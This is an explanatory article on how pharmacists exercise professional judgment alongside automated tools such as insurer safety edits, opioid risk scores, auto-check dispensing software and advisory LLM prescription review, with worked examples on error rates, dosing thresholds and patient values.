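# Pharmacists' Professional Judgment and Automated Decision Systems

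## What pharmacists check and what software now does

Professional judgment in pharmacy is a pharmacist's reasoned decision about what to do for a particular patient, which the pharmacist must be able to justify. Pharmacists use it to decide whether a prescribed medicine suits the patient and whether to supply, query or refuse it. Software now does much of the checking involved. Dispensing programs warn of drug interactions, cameras identify pills, and statistical models score patients for risk. Some hospitals have begun to test large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text, which can read a prescription record and write an assessment of it. A few programs clear certain prescriptions without a pharmacist looking at them. Pharmacy regulators and professional bodies say such systems must not replace the pharmacist's judgment, which they treat as a safeguard for patients.

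The value of a pharmacist's judgment as a safeguard depends partly on which steps of dispensing require it and how much the software lets the pharmacist decide.

### One prescription, from arrival to handover

*The dispensing process* (Pharmaceutical Society of Australia (PSA), 2019) divides dispensing into nine steps: receiving the prescription, reviewing the medicines, considering supply, contacting the prescriber where necessary, recording, selecting the medicine, labelling it, supplying it with advice, and following up. Other countries divide the tasks differently, but the list is adequate for a hypothetical American case. A 70-year-old woman who hurt her back in a fall brings in a prescription for thirty days of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. She takes diazepam, a benzodiazepine sedative, and has not taken an opioid for years. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people,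 covers her medicines.

The pharmacist first checks that the prescription is valid and that the prescriber had the authority to write it. The pharmacist then does a clinical check, also called prescription review, to decide whether the medicine suits the patient. PSA expects the pharmacist to identify the patient correctly, determine what the prescriber intended, review the medication history and look for relevant information in other sources, such as national digital records. Opioids and benzodiazepines together can slow breathing dangerously, but the prescription may not show whether the patient's doctor knows about the diazepam, or whether the doctor chose thirty days or accepted a default on a screen.

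The oldest programs at this step apply rules that people wrote, such as one that shows an alert if the record lists drug A and the new prescription is for drug B. *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice*, a practical guide in the Pharmaceutical Journal, lists interactions, contraindications and dose limits among the problems these alerts can detect. Keeping the rules up to date takes a lot of work. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a hospital system, more than twenty years old, whose rules doctors and pharmacists coded by hand.

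In the woman's case, an alert comes from her insurer. Medicare drug plans run automatic checks, called edits, on each claim while the patient is still at the counter. According to *Medicare Part D Opioid Policies*, by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), one edit triggers when a patient takes opioids and benzodiazepines at the same time, and the pharmacist should then do an additional safety review. The rule covers the combination of drugs but not her fall or how long she has tolerated diazepam.

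A risk score, by contrast, takes its weights from data on past patients. The best-known American example is the Overdose Risk Score in NarxCare, a platform that draws on state databases of dispensed controlled drugs. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, it is used in more than 20 states and at five of the six major pharmacy retailers. The score runs from 000 to 999 and comes from a logistic regression on ten inputs, including the number of prescribers, the number of pharmacies and thresholds of daily opioid dose. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum z into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). According to *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026), the weights come from data on more than 5,000 people who died of unintentional overdoses in one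 Midwestern state, matched by age and gender to 500,000 people there who had controlled-drug prescriptions and did not die of an overdose.

Bamboo Health says that the score does not predict whether anyone will overdose, and that nobody should refuse a medicine because of the score alone. The disclaimer is odd, because the model was fitted to distinguish overdose deaths from other patients, but the inputs do leave out respiratory disease, mental illness and any earlier overdose. A woman with severe lung disease might well score low if she has one doctor and one pharmacy. The platform also shows Narx Scores, which do not use a trained model. They rank a patient's exposure against that of other people in the state database, and the last digit gives the number of active prescriptions, so a narcotic score of 504 means four active prescriptions. Pharmacists have to know these conventions, because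 Bamboo Health also displays 000 when the data for a Narx Score are missing.

LLMs can take in the diagnosis along with the drugs. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses an open-source model running on a Shanghai teaching hospital's own server. The program looks up each drug's code in a database of 583 entries from package inserts and copies the matching passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The passages cover indications, dosage, contraindications, interactions and precautions for special groups of patients. The rest of the prompt defines the model as an advisory tool, lists nine dimensions of review, and requires the answer to give the problem, the evidence and a recommended action. If a drug has no match in the database, the program flags it for a pharmacist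 to review by hand.

Such a model could check whether back pain is an approved use for oxycodone, which a table of interacting drugs cannot do. But Liu and colleagues kept only the patient's age, sex and diagnosis and the drug, dose, route and frequency, so a sedative from an earlier prescription would presumably not have appeared in the record. They tested the system on past prescriptions, and the pharmacist could accept, revise or dismiss each comment or add others.

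The pharmacist then chooses whether to supply, query or refuse. A query usually means calling the prescriber. *Contract Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Part D Opioid Safety Edits* (Duran, 2026), a memo to Medicare drug plans, lists the usual outcomes of these calls when the daily opioid dose is high. The prescriber confirms the prescription, explains that the patient is exempt from the safety edit, or fails to confirm that the medicine is necessary, or the pharmacist cannot reach the prescriber. Duran states that even if the prescriber confirms the prescription, the pharmacist can still decline to fill it on clinical judgment.

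If the pharmacist decides to supply the medicine, the next task is product verification, which means checking that the medicine in the container is the one on the prescription. PDL's *Guide to Good Dispensing* (2023), from an Australian organisation that insures pharmacists, tells staff to compare the drug, strength, dosage form and quantity with the prescription, and to check the expiry date and directions when they label the pack. Product verification is narrower than the clinical check, and a pharmacy can get one right and the other wrong. In British pharmacies, according to Community Pharmacy England, pharmacists assess whether the prescription is clinically appropriate, while a suitable member of the team may do the accuracy check.

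Henn's *Intelligent pill counter released by Eyecon* describes a pill-counting machine that now examines each tablet's size, shape, colour and printed markings as staff dispense it. The machine flags discrepancies, detects tablets left in the funnel that could drop into the next patient's bottle, and stores a colour image of every fill. It might well catch the wrong strength of oxycodone, but it does not assess whether the patient should have oxycodone at all.

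At handover, PSA expects the pharmacist to check the whole order again, confirm the patient's identity, and counsel the patient where appropriate. The pharmacist can also return to the clinical check because of something learned during counselling, for instance if the woman mentions that she drinks in the evenings. NUHS (2026), a Singapore hospital group, has built a tool called MedTriage to sort patients into those who need counselling in person, such as those with new medicines, and those who could use home delivery or a locker instead. A companion tool, MedVerify, flags medication orders for review. In one case it flagged metoclopramide, for nausea, together with olanzapine, an antipsychotic, because the pair may cause movement disorders. NUHS plans to introduce both tools from the end of 2027.

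According to Community Pharmacy England's *Pharmacy supervision legislation to come into force in 2026*, British pharmacists could authorise their teams to hand out checked and bagged prescriptions from 7 January 2026. From 10 December 2026 they can also authorise pharmacy technicians to carry out or supervise the preparation and dispensing of medicines. Several people may handle one prescription, and the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), the British regulator, commends a pharmacy whose staff write on every prescription who screened it, who labelled and assembled it, who checked its accuracy and who handed it out.

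### What happens after the output appears

An output can advise, it can block the work until someone acts, or it can take effect by itself.

Advice, such as the overdose score, the LLM's comments and the pill counter's flags, leaves the pharmacist to decide what to do next. Advice that proposes an action is a recommendation. The pharmacist may follow it, look further or set it aside.

Pharmacists can lift some blocks on their own but not others. The Medicare Rights Center's *Safety edits for opioid prescriptions* (2026) distinguishes soft edits, which a pharmacist can override with a code, from hard edits, which generally need approval from the insurance plan. The woman's diazepam triggers a soft edit. Her thirty-day supply of oxycodone triggers a hard one, because Medicare plans limit patients who have not recently filled an opioid prescription to seven days' supply. The pharmacist could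 supply information for an override if, for example, she had cancer pain or was already taking opioids under an earlier plan. Neither is true, so the edit is a hard stop, which the pharmacist cannot lift alone. She can have up to seven days' supply now, or request a decision from the plan on the rest. The restriction applies to coverage. CMS's *A Prescriber's Guide to Medicare Prescription Drug (Part D) Opioid Policies* (2025) says that a similar edit for very high doses stops the pharmacy from processing the prescription under Medicare's drug benefit.

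An automated decision takes effect without a person making it. Cegedim Healthcare's *Clinical Check* documents an English dispensing system that marks a repeat prescription "Checked - Auto" if someone manually checked the same medicine within a set period of up to six months, the directions and quantity have not changed, and there are no new warnings. Staff can then print the labels straight away. Schedule 2 and 3 controlled drugs never qualify, so oxycodone would always need a manual check.

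A program's technique does not determine which of these roles its output has. Cegedim Healthcare's conditions are simple fixed rules, yet they can clear a prescription, whereas the far more complex LLM in Shanghai could only comment. Changing a setting can also change a program's role. *The final frontier*, an undated launch article in P3pharmacy, describes two modes of Titan.X, a British system that learns from pharmacists' past checks. In "assisted" mode a pharmacist approves each result, while in "full" mode the pharmacist no longer sees the prescriptions that qualify.

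### Which of these programs count as AI

The GPhC's *Position statement* on AI takes its definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A machine counts as an AI system if it "infers, from the input it receives", which predictions, content, advice or decisions to produce, and if these can affect its physical or digital surroundings. Its objectives may be stated or only implied. The GPhC lists clinical checks in dispensing systems among the possible uses, and holds that AI should not replace professional judgment.

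An LLM clearly fits that definition, and so does a score learned from data. A list of interacting drugs that a pharmacist typed in is a harder case, because it is debatable whether looking up a pair counts as inference. The Pharmacists' Defence Association's *AI uses in healthcare* (2026) counts automated and algorithmic systems as AI wherever they influence professional decisions, workflows or patient care, which avoids this question. The wider usage is more practical for a study of judgment, because a hand-written rule can delay a patient's medicine as effectively as a trained model can.

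### How to count a checker's errors

Suppose a program checks 100 invented prescriptions, ten of which have a problem. It flags nine of those ten and also 18 of the 90 sound ones.

| | Real problem | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 72 | 73 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the checker flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of sound prescriptions that it leaves unflagged, here 72 out of 90, or 80%. The alerts on the other 18 sound prescriptions are false alarms. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem, here 9 out of 27, or one in three. Pharmacists experience this last figure most directly, and it can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are fairly high.

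It also falls as problems become rarer. If p is the share of prescriptions with a real problem, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

If only 2% of prescriptions had problems, about one in twelve of the same program's alerts would be correct. Overall accuracy, the share of all prescriptions that the checker classifies correctly, can make a worse program look better. When 10% of prescriptions have problems, the program above scores 81%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90% while missing every problem.

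One of the 73 unflagged prescriptions has a real problem, and *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* warns pharmacists not to treat the absence of an alert as proof of safety.

All of these figures depend on a judgment about which prescriptions have a real problem, and another pharmacist usually makes that judgment. Liu and colleagues had two supervising pharmacists assess every prescription independently and a deputy chief pharmacist settle disagreements, so they measured the software against pharmacists' professional judgment.

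The distinction between sound and faulty prescriptions can also be less clear than it is in the table. *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* describes a child with a kidney disorder whose potassium dose set off a high-severity alert. The dose exceeded the standard maximum, but the prescription was appropriate because the child was losing potassium in the urine. That alert would count as a false alarm in the table, although according to the guide the prescription still needed review and justification.

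## What professional judgment means in pharmacy

A decision counts as professional judgment if the pharmacist draws on knowledge of medicines, considers the facts about the particular patient, weighs the risks and benefits along with what the patient wants, decides despite some uncertainty, and can justify the decision afterwards. For example, a pharmacist who supplies a high dose of potassium for a child has to know that it exceeds the usual maximum, find out why, and be able to defend supplying it.

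In Britain, Standard 5 of the GPhC's *Standards for pharmacy professionals* (2017) makes professional judgment a duty: "Pharmacy professionals must use their professional judgement". The standard doesn't define judgment, but gives examples of what it may involve, including balancing one person's needs against those of society, handling conflicting legal and professional responsibilities, and working out with the person what is right for them. Tang's *Exploring professional judgement*, written for the Royal Pharmaceutical Society in 2010, comes closer to a definition. It describes judgment as using accumulated knowledge and experience to make an informed decision that takes account of the law, ethics and the circumstances.

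### The parts of the definition

Pharmacists' professional judgment draws on a wide range of knowledge. *Exploring the factors influencing pharmacists' therapeutic reasoning in decision-making* (Rainkie, Nazar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which eight Canadian pharmacists with prescribing rights thought aloud through three written cases each and were interviewed within a week. The study identified 35 factors that the pharmacists considered, from how quickly a drug starts to work to whether a public insurer covers it. Some of their reasoning would apply to any patient with the disease, while some was specific to the patient, as when a pharmacist ruled out beta blockers for a man with high blood pressure because he had asthma.

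Pharmacists may not always pay enough attention to the patient. *Clinical decision-making*, by Wright, Anakin and Duffull, notes that a pharmacist who checks a prescription without data about the patient may hardly get beyond gathering information. Even with the patient present, pharmacists can concentrate on the prescription. In a study by Solh Dost, Guignard and colleagues (2025), *Community pharmacists' practices and clinical reasoning towards hospital discharge prescription*, people trained to play a patient visited 14 pharmacists in Geneva. Thirteen checked and completed the medication history, but only seven assessed whether the patient had trouble taking the medicines, and only five considered the patient's own opinions and resources. One later admitted looking at the prescription more than at the patient. These pharmacists had volunteered and knew when the visit would come, so ordinary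 practice may well be worse.

Weighing means comparing the options by their likely effects, which Wright and colleagues take to include effects on the patient's finances and family as well as on health. A consideration can matter more in some cases than in others. Rainkie and colleagues found that 11 of their 35 factors, including cost, could rule a treatment out if they mattered enough, and otherwise only changed its ranking. Other considerations, such as employers' targets and incentives, should carry no weight of their own. The GPhC expects pharmacists to manage these so that care reflects the person's needs.

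Pharmacists should consider the patient's wishes when weighing benefits and risks, and in Wright and colleagues' model they also make the final decision with the patient. The patient's wishes can't determine the decision alone, since a patient may want a medicine that would harm them. But a pharmacist who never asks what the patient is trying to achieve lacks some of the information needed to compare benefits and risks.

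Wright and colleagues hold that every decision involves judgment, because almost every treatment has both benefits and risks and someone has to weigh them. The answer would be fixed only if an option had no risks or no benefits. They disagree with an earlier author, Bryant, who held that clinical judgment is necessary only where there is no evidence to guide the decision. Wright and colleagues' view seems better, because a large trial can show how often a drug prevents a stroke and how often it causes a bleed without showing which of the two a particular patient would rather risk. The Alberta College of Pharmacy, a Canadian regulator, likewise describes a pharmacy professional as someone who makes the best possible decisions "given ambiguity and adversity".

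The last part, being able to justify the decision, is the most difficult. The GPhC repeats this requirement in its statement on AI, but the requirement is older than the statement and applies to every decision. Tang breaks judgment into six steps: identify the issue, gather the relevant information, identify the options, weigh them, choose one that can be justified, and, where the matter is significant, record the reasons. Practitioners don't always follow these steps. For *Cognitive processes in pharmacists' clinical decision-making* (2024), Mertens, Kempen and colleagues interviewed 16 Dutch pharmacists, who struggled to describe how they made decisions and sometimes compared the process to an "automatic pilot".

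The definition requires that pharmacists can give good reasons when someone challenges a decision. It does not require them to have reached the decision through conscious steps, because that would exclude much skilled work. One weakness is that a person can invent a respectable reason after the event. The definition also leaves room for hunches, which are good reasons to look further but poor justifications by themselves. *Criteria pharmacists use to refer patients to a post discharge pharmacist review* (2025) describes pharmacists who referred some patients to a clinic because they felt "worried". When asked, they could point to confusion, frailty, missed doses or high-risk medicines. The study also cites evidence that junior doctors could not predict which patients would come to harm from their medicines within eight weeks of discharge, but it found no equivalent test of pharmacists.

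### Where the law relies on judgment

US federal law has referred to pharmacists' professional judgment since 1990. The rule, set out in the Social Security Administration's *Payment for Covered Outpatient Drugs* (42 USC 1396r-8), concerns Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It requires states to set counselling standards under which pharmacists offer to discuss the matters they deem significant "in the exercise of the pharmacist's professional judgment". CMS traces this requirement to section 4401 of the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990. The law lists eight topics, including side effects, storage and what to do about a missed dose, but the pharmacist decides which matter most. For example, a pharmacist might emphasise drowsiness to a patient who drives a bus. Pharmacists must also make a reasonable effort to record their comments on the treatment and the patient's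 history.

The same law requires a review of each prescription against fixed criteria before it is filled. The federal regulation *Prospective drug review* (eCFR) requires screening against "predetermined standards" for problems such as duplicate treatment, interactions and incorrect doses. Pharmacists use their judgment once the screen finds a problem. Hawaii's Medicaid programme, Med-QUEST, instructs pharmacists who receive an alert to review the prescription alongside the patient's profile and use their professional judgment to decide whether to dispense.

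A law can require pharmacists to use their judgment without ensuring that they do. According to *Pharmacists Neglecting Their Duty to Counsel*, in Pharmacy Times, almost every state extended the counselling rules to all patients, but a federal inspector found in the 1990s that fewer than 42% of pharmacists were offering counselling.

21 CFR 1306.04, *Purpose of issue of prescription*, requires that a prescription for a controlled drug have a legitimate medical purpose and that the prescriber issue it in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is responsible for proper prescribing and dispensing, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". The rule never uses the word "judgment", but it only makes sense if pharmacists assess the circumstances of the prescription, because nobody can tell from a signature and date whether its purpose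 is legitimate.

In England, paragraph 29 ("Professional Standards") of the terms of service in the 2013 National Health Service (NHS) pharmacy regulations requires pharmacists to exercise any professional judgment in line with the standards generally accepted in the profession. A sincere opinion is therefore not enough if other pharmacists would find it indefensible.

### How judgment differs from similar ideas

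Pharmacists' judgment draws on facts they have learned, such as that anti-inflammatory painkillers like ibuprofen can damage weak kidneys. One hospital pharmacist told Mertens and colleagues about noticing that a patient on such a painkiller had poor kidney function, and asking whether the patient should stop taking it. The answer depends on how poor the kidney function is, how bad the pain would be without the drug, and what else could treat the pain. In *What makes profession expertise different?*, MacFarlane (2026) argues that pharmacy's future depends less on what pharmacists know than on how they use it.

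A protocol sets out in advance what to do in a type of case. In *When procedures meet practice in community pharmacies*, a pharmacist describes a dying patient whose doctor has left the quantity off a prescription for midazolam, a sedative under controlled-drug rules. The doctor offers to come and sign it in an hour, by which time the patient could be dead. The procedure requires the pharmacist to wait. To exercise professional judgment, the pharmacist has to weigh the missing quantity and the reason for the rule against what an hour's delay would do to the patient. Deciding to wait can also be a professional judgment, for instance if there is enough midazolam in the house. Some participants in the study worried that departing from procedure would expose them to disciplinary action or litigation.

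The boundary between professional judgment and clinical reasoning is less settled because writers use the terms differently. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *How to use clinical reasoning in pharmacy* includes shared decision-making in clinical reasoning. Wright and colleagues use "reasoning" more narrowly, to mean interpreting the information and producing a set of workable options, and "judgment" to mean weighing those options. A pharmacist in the Dutch interviews described a case that shows the difference. A patient is taking a stomach-protecting drug for no apparent reason. The record shows that the patient once took aspirin, which can irritate the stomach, and that someone stopped the aspirin but not the protective drug. The pharmacist uses clinical reasoning to work this out, then judgment to decide whether to propose stopping the drug now, since the patient may have other reasons to fear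 stomach bleeding.

Autonomy is the authority to act without someone else's permission, and a pharmacist can have sound judgment with very little of it. The Dutch pharmacists could not prescribe, whereas the Canadians in the study by Rainkie and colleagues could. Suppose a pharmacist from each country makes the same judgment, that an antibiotic interacts badly with a patient's heart medicine and another would be safer. The Canadian may be able to prescribe the alternative, while the Dutch pharmacist has to persuade the doctor.

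Personal conscience concerns what the pharmacist finds morally acceptable, and the GPhC has separate guidance on religion, personal values and beliefs. Two pharmacists might both decline to sell a woman an emergency contraceptive pill, one because he objects to emergency contraception on religious grounds, and the other because she takes an epilepsy drug that would make the pill less effective. The second pharmacist helps her get a more reliable method. A useful test for telling conscience from professional judgment is whether the decision would change if the facts about the patient changed. If the woman did not take the epilepsy drug, the second pharmacist would sell her the pill and the first would still decline.

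Professional judgment requires more than discretion, which is permission to choose. A Geneva pharmacist told Solh Dost and colleagues that "when the prescription is long", the immediate recommendation is always a pillbox. The pharmacist is free to recommend one, and pillboxes help some people. But a patient who skips tablets because of side effects needs something else, and a pharmacist who recommends pillboxes automatically can't identify that patient. Tang makes the same distinction in warning that professional judgment is "not a blanket defence", nor an excuse for the most convenient choice.

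### A dose above the labelled range

Suppose a man with advanced cancer brings in a 30-day prescription for 120 tablets of an opioid painkiller, each of 100 mg. Under the federal Medicaid rule, the daily dose is strength times quantity divided by days of supply, here 400 mg. If the label's range ends at 200 mg and the predetermined standards follow the label, the prescription counts as "incorrect drug dosage". In the regulation, that phrase means that the dose lies outside the standards, which does not establish that it is wrong for this man.

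The pharmacist has to find out how he came to be on 400 mg. If his specialists raised the dose in steps over several months, and he is alert, breathing normally and still in pain, it may be right. The same dose could kill someone who had never taken opioids. The decision also depends on the aim of treatment. Mertens and colleagues include establishing the desired outcome and timeframe in clinical judgment, and one of their hospital pharmacists gave the example of a terminal patient, where the pharmacist needs to hear from the doctor how treatment will proceed. Constipation and drowsiness still matter to a dying man, but harm that takes ten years to develop does not. He might also prefer a lower dose if he would accept more pain to stay awake when his children visit.

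The definition works well in this case, provided that the pharmacist does not accept the words "palliative care" as enough to justify the dose. Palliative prescriptions contain errors too, and if last month's dose was 40 mg a day, a misplaced zero is a more likely explanation than a tenfold rise in pain. To justify supplying 400 mg, the pharmacist has to mention the earlier doses, how the patient tolerated them, and what the doctor intended.

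### A valid prescription that a pharmacist should refuse

A prescription can be genuine, complete and within the doctor's authority, and still be unsafe to supply. For example, a doctor might prescribe amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without knowing that the patient once nearly died of a reaction to penicillin. If the patient mentions this at the counter, the pharmacist should refuse to fill the prescription, even though it is valid, and ask the doctor for an alternative. A valid prescription allows the pharmacist to supply the medicine, but the pharmacist uses the clinical check to decide whether to do so. The Canadian *Professional Responsibility Principles* describe the attitude required, in which pharmacists balance trust in colleagues with critical evaluation.

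Controlled drugs complicate the case because a prescription that looks valid may not be. Under 21 CFR 1306.04, an order is not legally a prescription unless it is written in the usual course of treatment or in legitimate and authorised research, and anyone who knowingly fills an invalid order faces penalties. Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) describes the law as providing for at least two gatekeepers. A pharmacist who knows that a doctor is selling oxycodone prescriptions does not need judgment to decide whether to fill them. Pharmacists need it earlier, when they only suspect a problem and must decide what to check, whom to call and when their doubts are serious enough to refuse.

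Regulators sometimes replace part of this judgment with a rule. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPhC inspection framework update adds guidance on supervision, websites and weight loss* (2026) reports that British pharmacies will fail an inspection if they supply weight-loss medicines without independently verifying the patient's weight, height or body mass index. If a valid prescription is based only on figures the patient typed into a web form, the pharmacist should therefore withhold the medicine until someone has checked those figures.

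Refusing to supply a medicine can harm the patient, even when it seems like the safe choice. The woman who hurt her back would go home in pain, and a patient who has taken opioids for years could go into withdrawal. A pharmacist therefore needs reasons as good for refusing a medicine as for supplying it. "She looked like an addict" is not a good enough reason, because it relies on a stereotype rather than facts about the patient.

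### Two competent pharmacists who decide differently

Tang accepts that two pharmacists with the same facts may choose different courses and both be correct, if a significant body of pharmacists could justify each choice. The profession could use this standard to excuse almost any variation. The Geneva study offers a way to test the standard, since all 14 pharmacists received the same case.

The patient had just spent four days in hospital with very high blood sugar. The discharge prescription doubled the doses of two older medicines, added a new diabetes drug, and left out the low-dose aspirin the patient had been taking, presumably because of an earlier transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke". The pharmacists could phone someone trained to play the prescriber. Twelve of them noticed the missing aspirin. To resolve the discrepancies, ten pharmacists contacted the prescriber, two dispensed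 without a doctor's approval, and two did not dispense the medicine in question.

Some of this variation could be legitimate. The hospital might have dropped the aspirin by mistake, which raises the risk of a stroke, or stopped it on purpose, for instance because of bleeding. Let p be the pharmacist's estimate of the chance that the hospital stopped it on purpose, H the harm of supplying it in that case, and S the harm of withholding it if the omission was a mistake. Supplying has an expected harm of p × H, and withholding has an expected harm of (1 − p) × S. Supplying is better when

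p < S / (S + H).

If a pharmacist thinks H is three times S, the threshold is one in four. A pharmacist who puts p at 20% should supply the aspirin, and a colleague who puts it at 30% should withhold it. Both estimates might be reasonable given what the patient can tell them. The numbers are invented, but the approach has a precedent in *Understanding the process of clinical judgement for pharmacists when making clinical decisions* (Duffull, Anakin and Wright, 2019), which uses game theory to express clinical judgment quantitatively.

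The formula also shows why most of the pharmacists called the prescriber. A clear answer from the prescriber moves p close to 0 or 1, so the two colleagues agree. A disagreement that a two-minute call would have resolved is therefore hard to defend as judgment. Tang makes a similar argument about a pharmacist who lends a patient a prescription-only medicine when an emergency supply would have been lawful. Pharmacists in Geneva said that they often cannot reach prescribers, and that they sometimes supply an omitted medicine on their own responsibility and document it carefully. The difficulty of reaching prescribers is a good reason to do this when nobody answers the call, but a weak one when the pharmacist hasn't tried calling.

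Other differences were plainly errors. Two of the 14 pharmacists did not notice that the aspirin was missing, so they did not weigh its absence. Solh Dost and colleagues found unsupported assumptions or similar faults in every participant's reasoning. One pharmacist thought of a change to the patient's cholesterol medicine but did not raise it because they had already phoned the doctor once. Another pharmacist might have called again, for reasons unrelated to the patient.

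A difference between two pharmacists is legitimate judgment if both knew the important facts or made a reasonable effort to get them, both considered the realistic options, and they still disagreed about the odds or how much each harm matters. The treatment choices that Rainkie and colleagues recorded look more like this kind of difference. For a woman with diabetes and a previous heart attack, one pharmacist preferred a GLP-1 drug because it was more likely to bring her blood sugar to target. They also describe a pharmacist who preferred empagliflozin, which is from another class, to a GLP-1 drug because the evidence for empagliflozin seemed stronger. The researchers designed the cases to have several reasonable answers but did not check the final choices against guidelines.

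When two decisions differ because of a missed fact, a reluctance to phone, or the time of day, the difference is inconsistency, even if both decisions turn out well. Agreement also proves little about judgment. In *Thinking in Pharmacy Practice*, every pharmacist supplied the medicine correctly in a simulation, but their complex reasoning became apparent only when they thought aloud. A reviewer therefore needs the reasons as well as the outcome to tell judgment from inconsistency. Tang suggests writing down the reasons at the time, for example in the patient's medication record, which also makes it harder to invent better reasons later.

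## How judgment differs from an algorithm's recommendation

A program can display reasons for its output, and a simple program will also be perfectly consistent. Following one recommendation from the record to the screen helps show what a pharmacist's judgment adds.

### From the record to the recommendation

Suppose a 78-year-old man brings in a prescription for gabapentin, 1,800 mg a day, for nerve pain after shingles. The kidneys clear gabapentin from the body, so in a patient with weak kidneys an ordinary dose can build up and cause drowsiness and falls. The dispensing program holds his age, his weight (76 kg) and his last blood level of creatinine (1.0 mg/dL), a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. It puts these inputs into the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a man estimates kidney function in millilitres per minute:

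clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine).

The calculated clearance is about 65. The program then applies a rule from the drug's American label, which gives a range of 900 to 3,600 mg a day for a clearance of 60 or more, and 400 to 1,400 mg a day for a clearance between 30 and 59. The prescribed dose is within the higher range, so no alert appears.

At the counter, the man mentions that his trousers keep slipping down. He has hardly eaten since his wife died, and he weighs 60 kg on the pharmacy's scales. With the new weight, the formula gives about 52, and the same rule now recommends no more than 1,400 mg a day. The formula and the rule worked as intended both times, but the first calculation used an out-of-date weight. Even 52 may be too high, because a man who has lost muscle produces less creatinine, so his blood level can look normal while his kidneys get worse. *Dear Abby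 PharmD, Should I second-guess AI's Every Move?* (Atherton, 2026), an advice column by an American clinical pharmacist, gives kidney decline despite a "normal" creatinine as an example of what software misses.

Somebody also chose the cut-off of 60. A man with a clearance of 61 has practically the same kidney function as a man with 59, but the program treats them differently. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs*, a review of software for patients with kidney impairment, describes a hospital system that alerted pharmacists and clinical pharmacologists when a patient on metformin, a diabetes drug, had an estimated filtration rate below 60. They checked the records and asked prescribers to reduce or stop the drug in 240 patients, and the prescribers agreed in 191. With a lower cut-off, the staff would have had fewer records to check but might have missed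 some of those patients.

A trained model would replace the label's rule with an estimate, such as a 30% chance that a patient like this one will have a fall or another serious side effect on the full dose. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that a model trained on population data produces probabilities for a population. Here, 30% means that about 30 in 100 patients with the same recorded data would be harmed. The estimate doesn't determine how any of them should be treated, so the program needs a threshold before it can recommend anything.

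The threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let H be the harm of keeping the full dose in a patient who then falls, and C the harm of the extra pain from cutting the dose in a patient who would not have fallen. Reducing the dose is better when the risk of a fall is above C / (C + H), by the same arithmetic as for the missing aspirin in Geneva. If a fall is four times as bad as the extra pain, the threshold is 20%, and the program should recommend a reduction for a patient with a 30% risk. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and it should not. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes such a threshold as determined by the patient's welfare, and criticizes clinical researchers for usually treating prediction as an end in itself instead of asking how it will inform treatment.

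Turning a score into a recommendation can change what people do, even if the score stays the same. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied American bail decisions in which judges received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge, presumably because a judge who follows one may be blamed less if the case goes badly. A pharmacist who sees "reduce dose" may well feel a similar pressure that "risk 30%" would not create.

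The threshold is harder to find in an LLM because its output is text. Whether the model produces "consider a lower dose", "avoid" or no warning at all depends on its training and the instructions in the prompt. Some risks are still mentioned and others left out as too small, even though nobody may ever have written down a number for the cutoff.

### Facts that the record lacks

Clinicians often argue that AI cannot replace them because they learn things that are not in the record. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians. One pharmacist described a tool that recommended a standard adult dose without accounting for the patient's herbal remedies. Patients sometimes don't mention these remedies because they don't think of them as medicine,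 and an AI that "does not know to ask" will miss the interaction. A hospital pharmacist said that tools validated on Western populations often misclassify the kidney function of elderly Jordanians, whose body composition differs from the reference values. These are opinions, and some participants were imagining future tools. But the same problem occurred in the gabapentin case, where the program could not learn that the man had lost 16 kg.

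This difference is much smaller when the program can ask questions. An LLM could ask every patient about herbal remedies, weight loss and falls, in the patient's own language, and would not skip the questions at closing time. Half of the pharmacists in the Geneva study skipped such questions.

The pharmacist still has an advantage in noticing things that nobody planned to ask about. A neurologist in Jordan said that clinical judgment includes what patients "do not say" and how they look when they speak. A pharmacist can notice that a patient's trousers have become loose and weigh him, and a widower may tell a pharmacist he has known for ten years what he would not type into a tablet. A camera could capture some of this, so the advantage is a practical one and will probably shrink as programs receive more kinds of input.

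### Values as well as probabilities

A senior clinical pharmacist told Abu Assab and colleagues that software can point out a possible interaction, but that a pharmacist should decide whether to stop a drug, substitute it, adjust the dose, monitor the patient or accept the risk "given the patient's priorities".

Software's recommendations depend on value judgments as well as facts. A threshold of 20% implies that a fall is four times as bad as the extra pain. The program applies this weighting to everyone, even to patients who don't share it. If the man with shingles lives alone and most fears lying on the floor with a broken hip, 20% may be too high for him. Another man might accept the risk of a fall because the pain keeps him awake every night. The pharmacist can ask each man which matters more to him and, with the prescriber, choose a dose accordingly.

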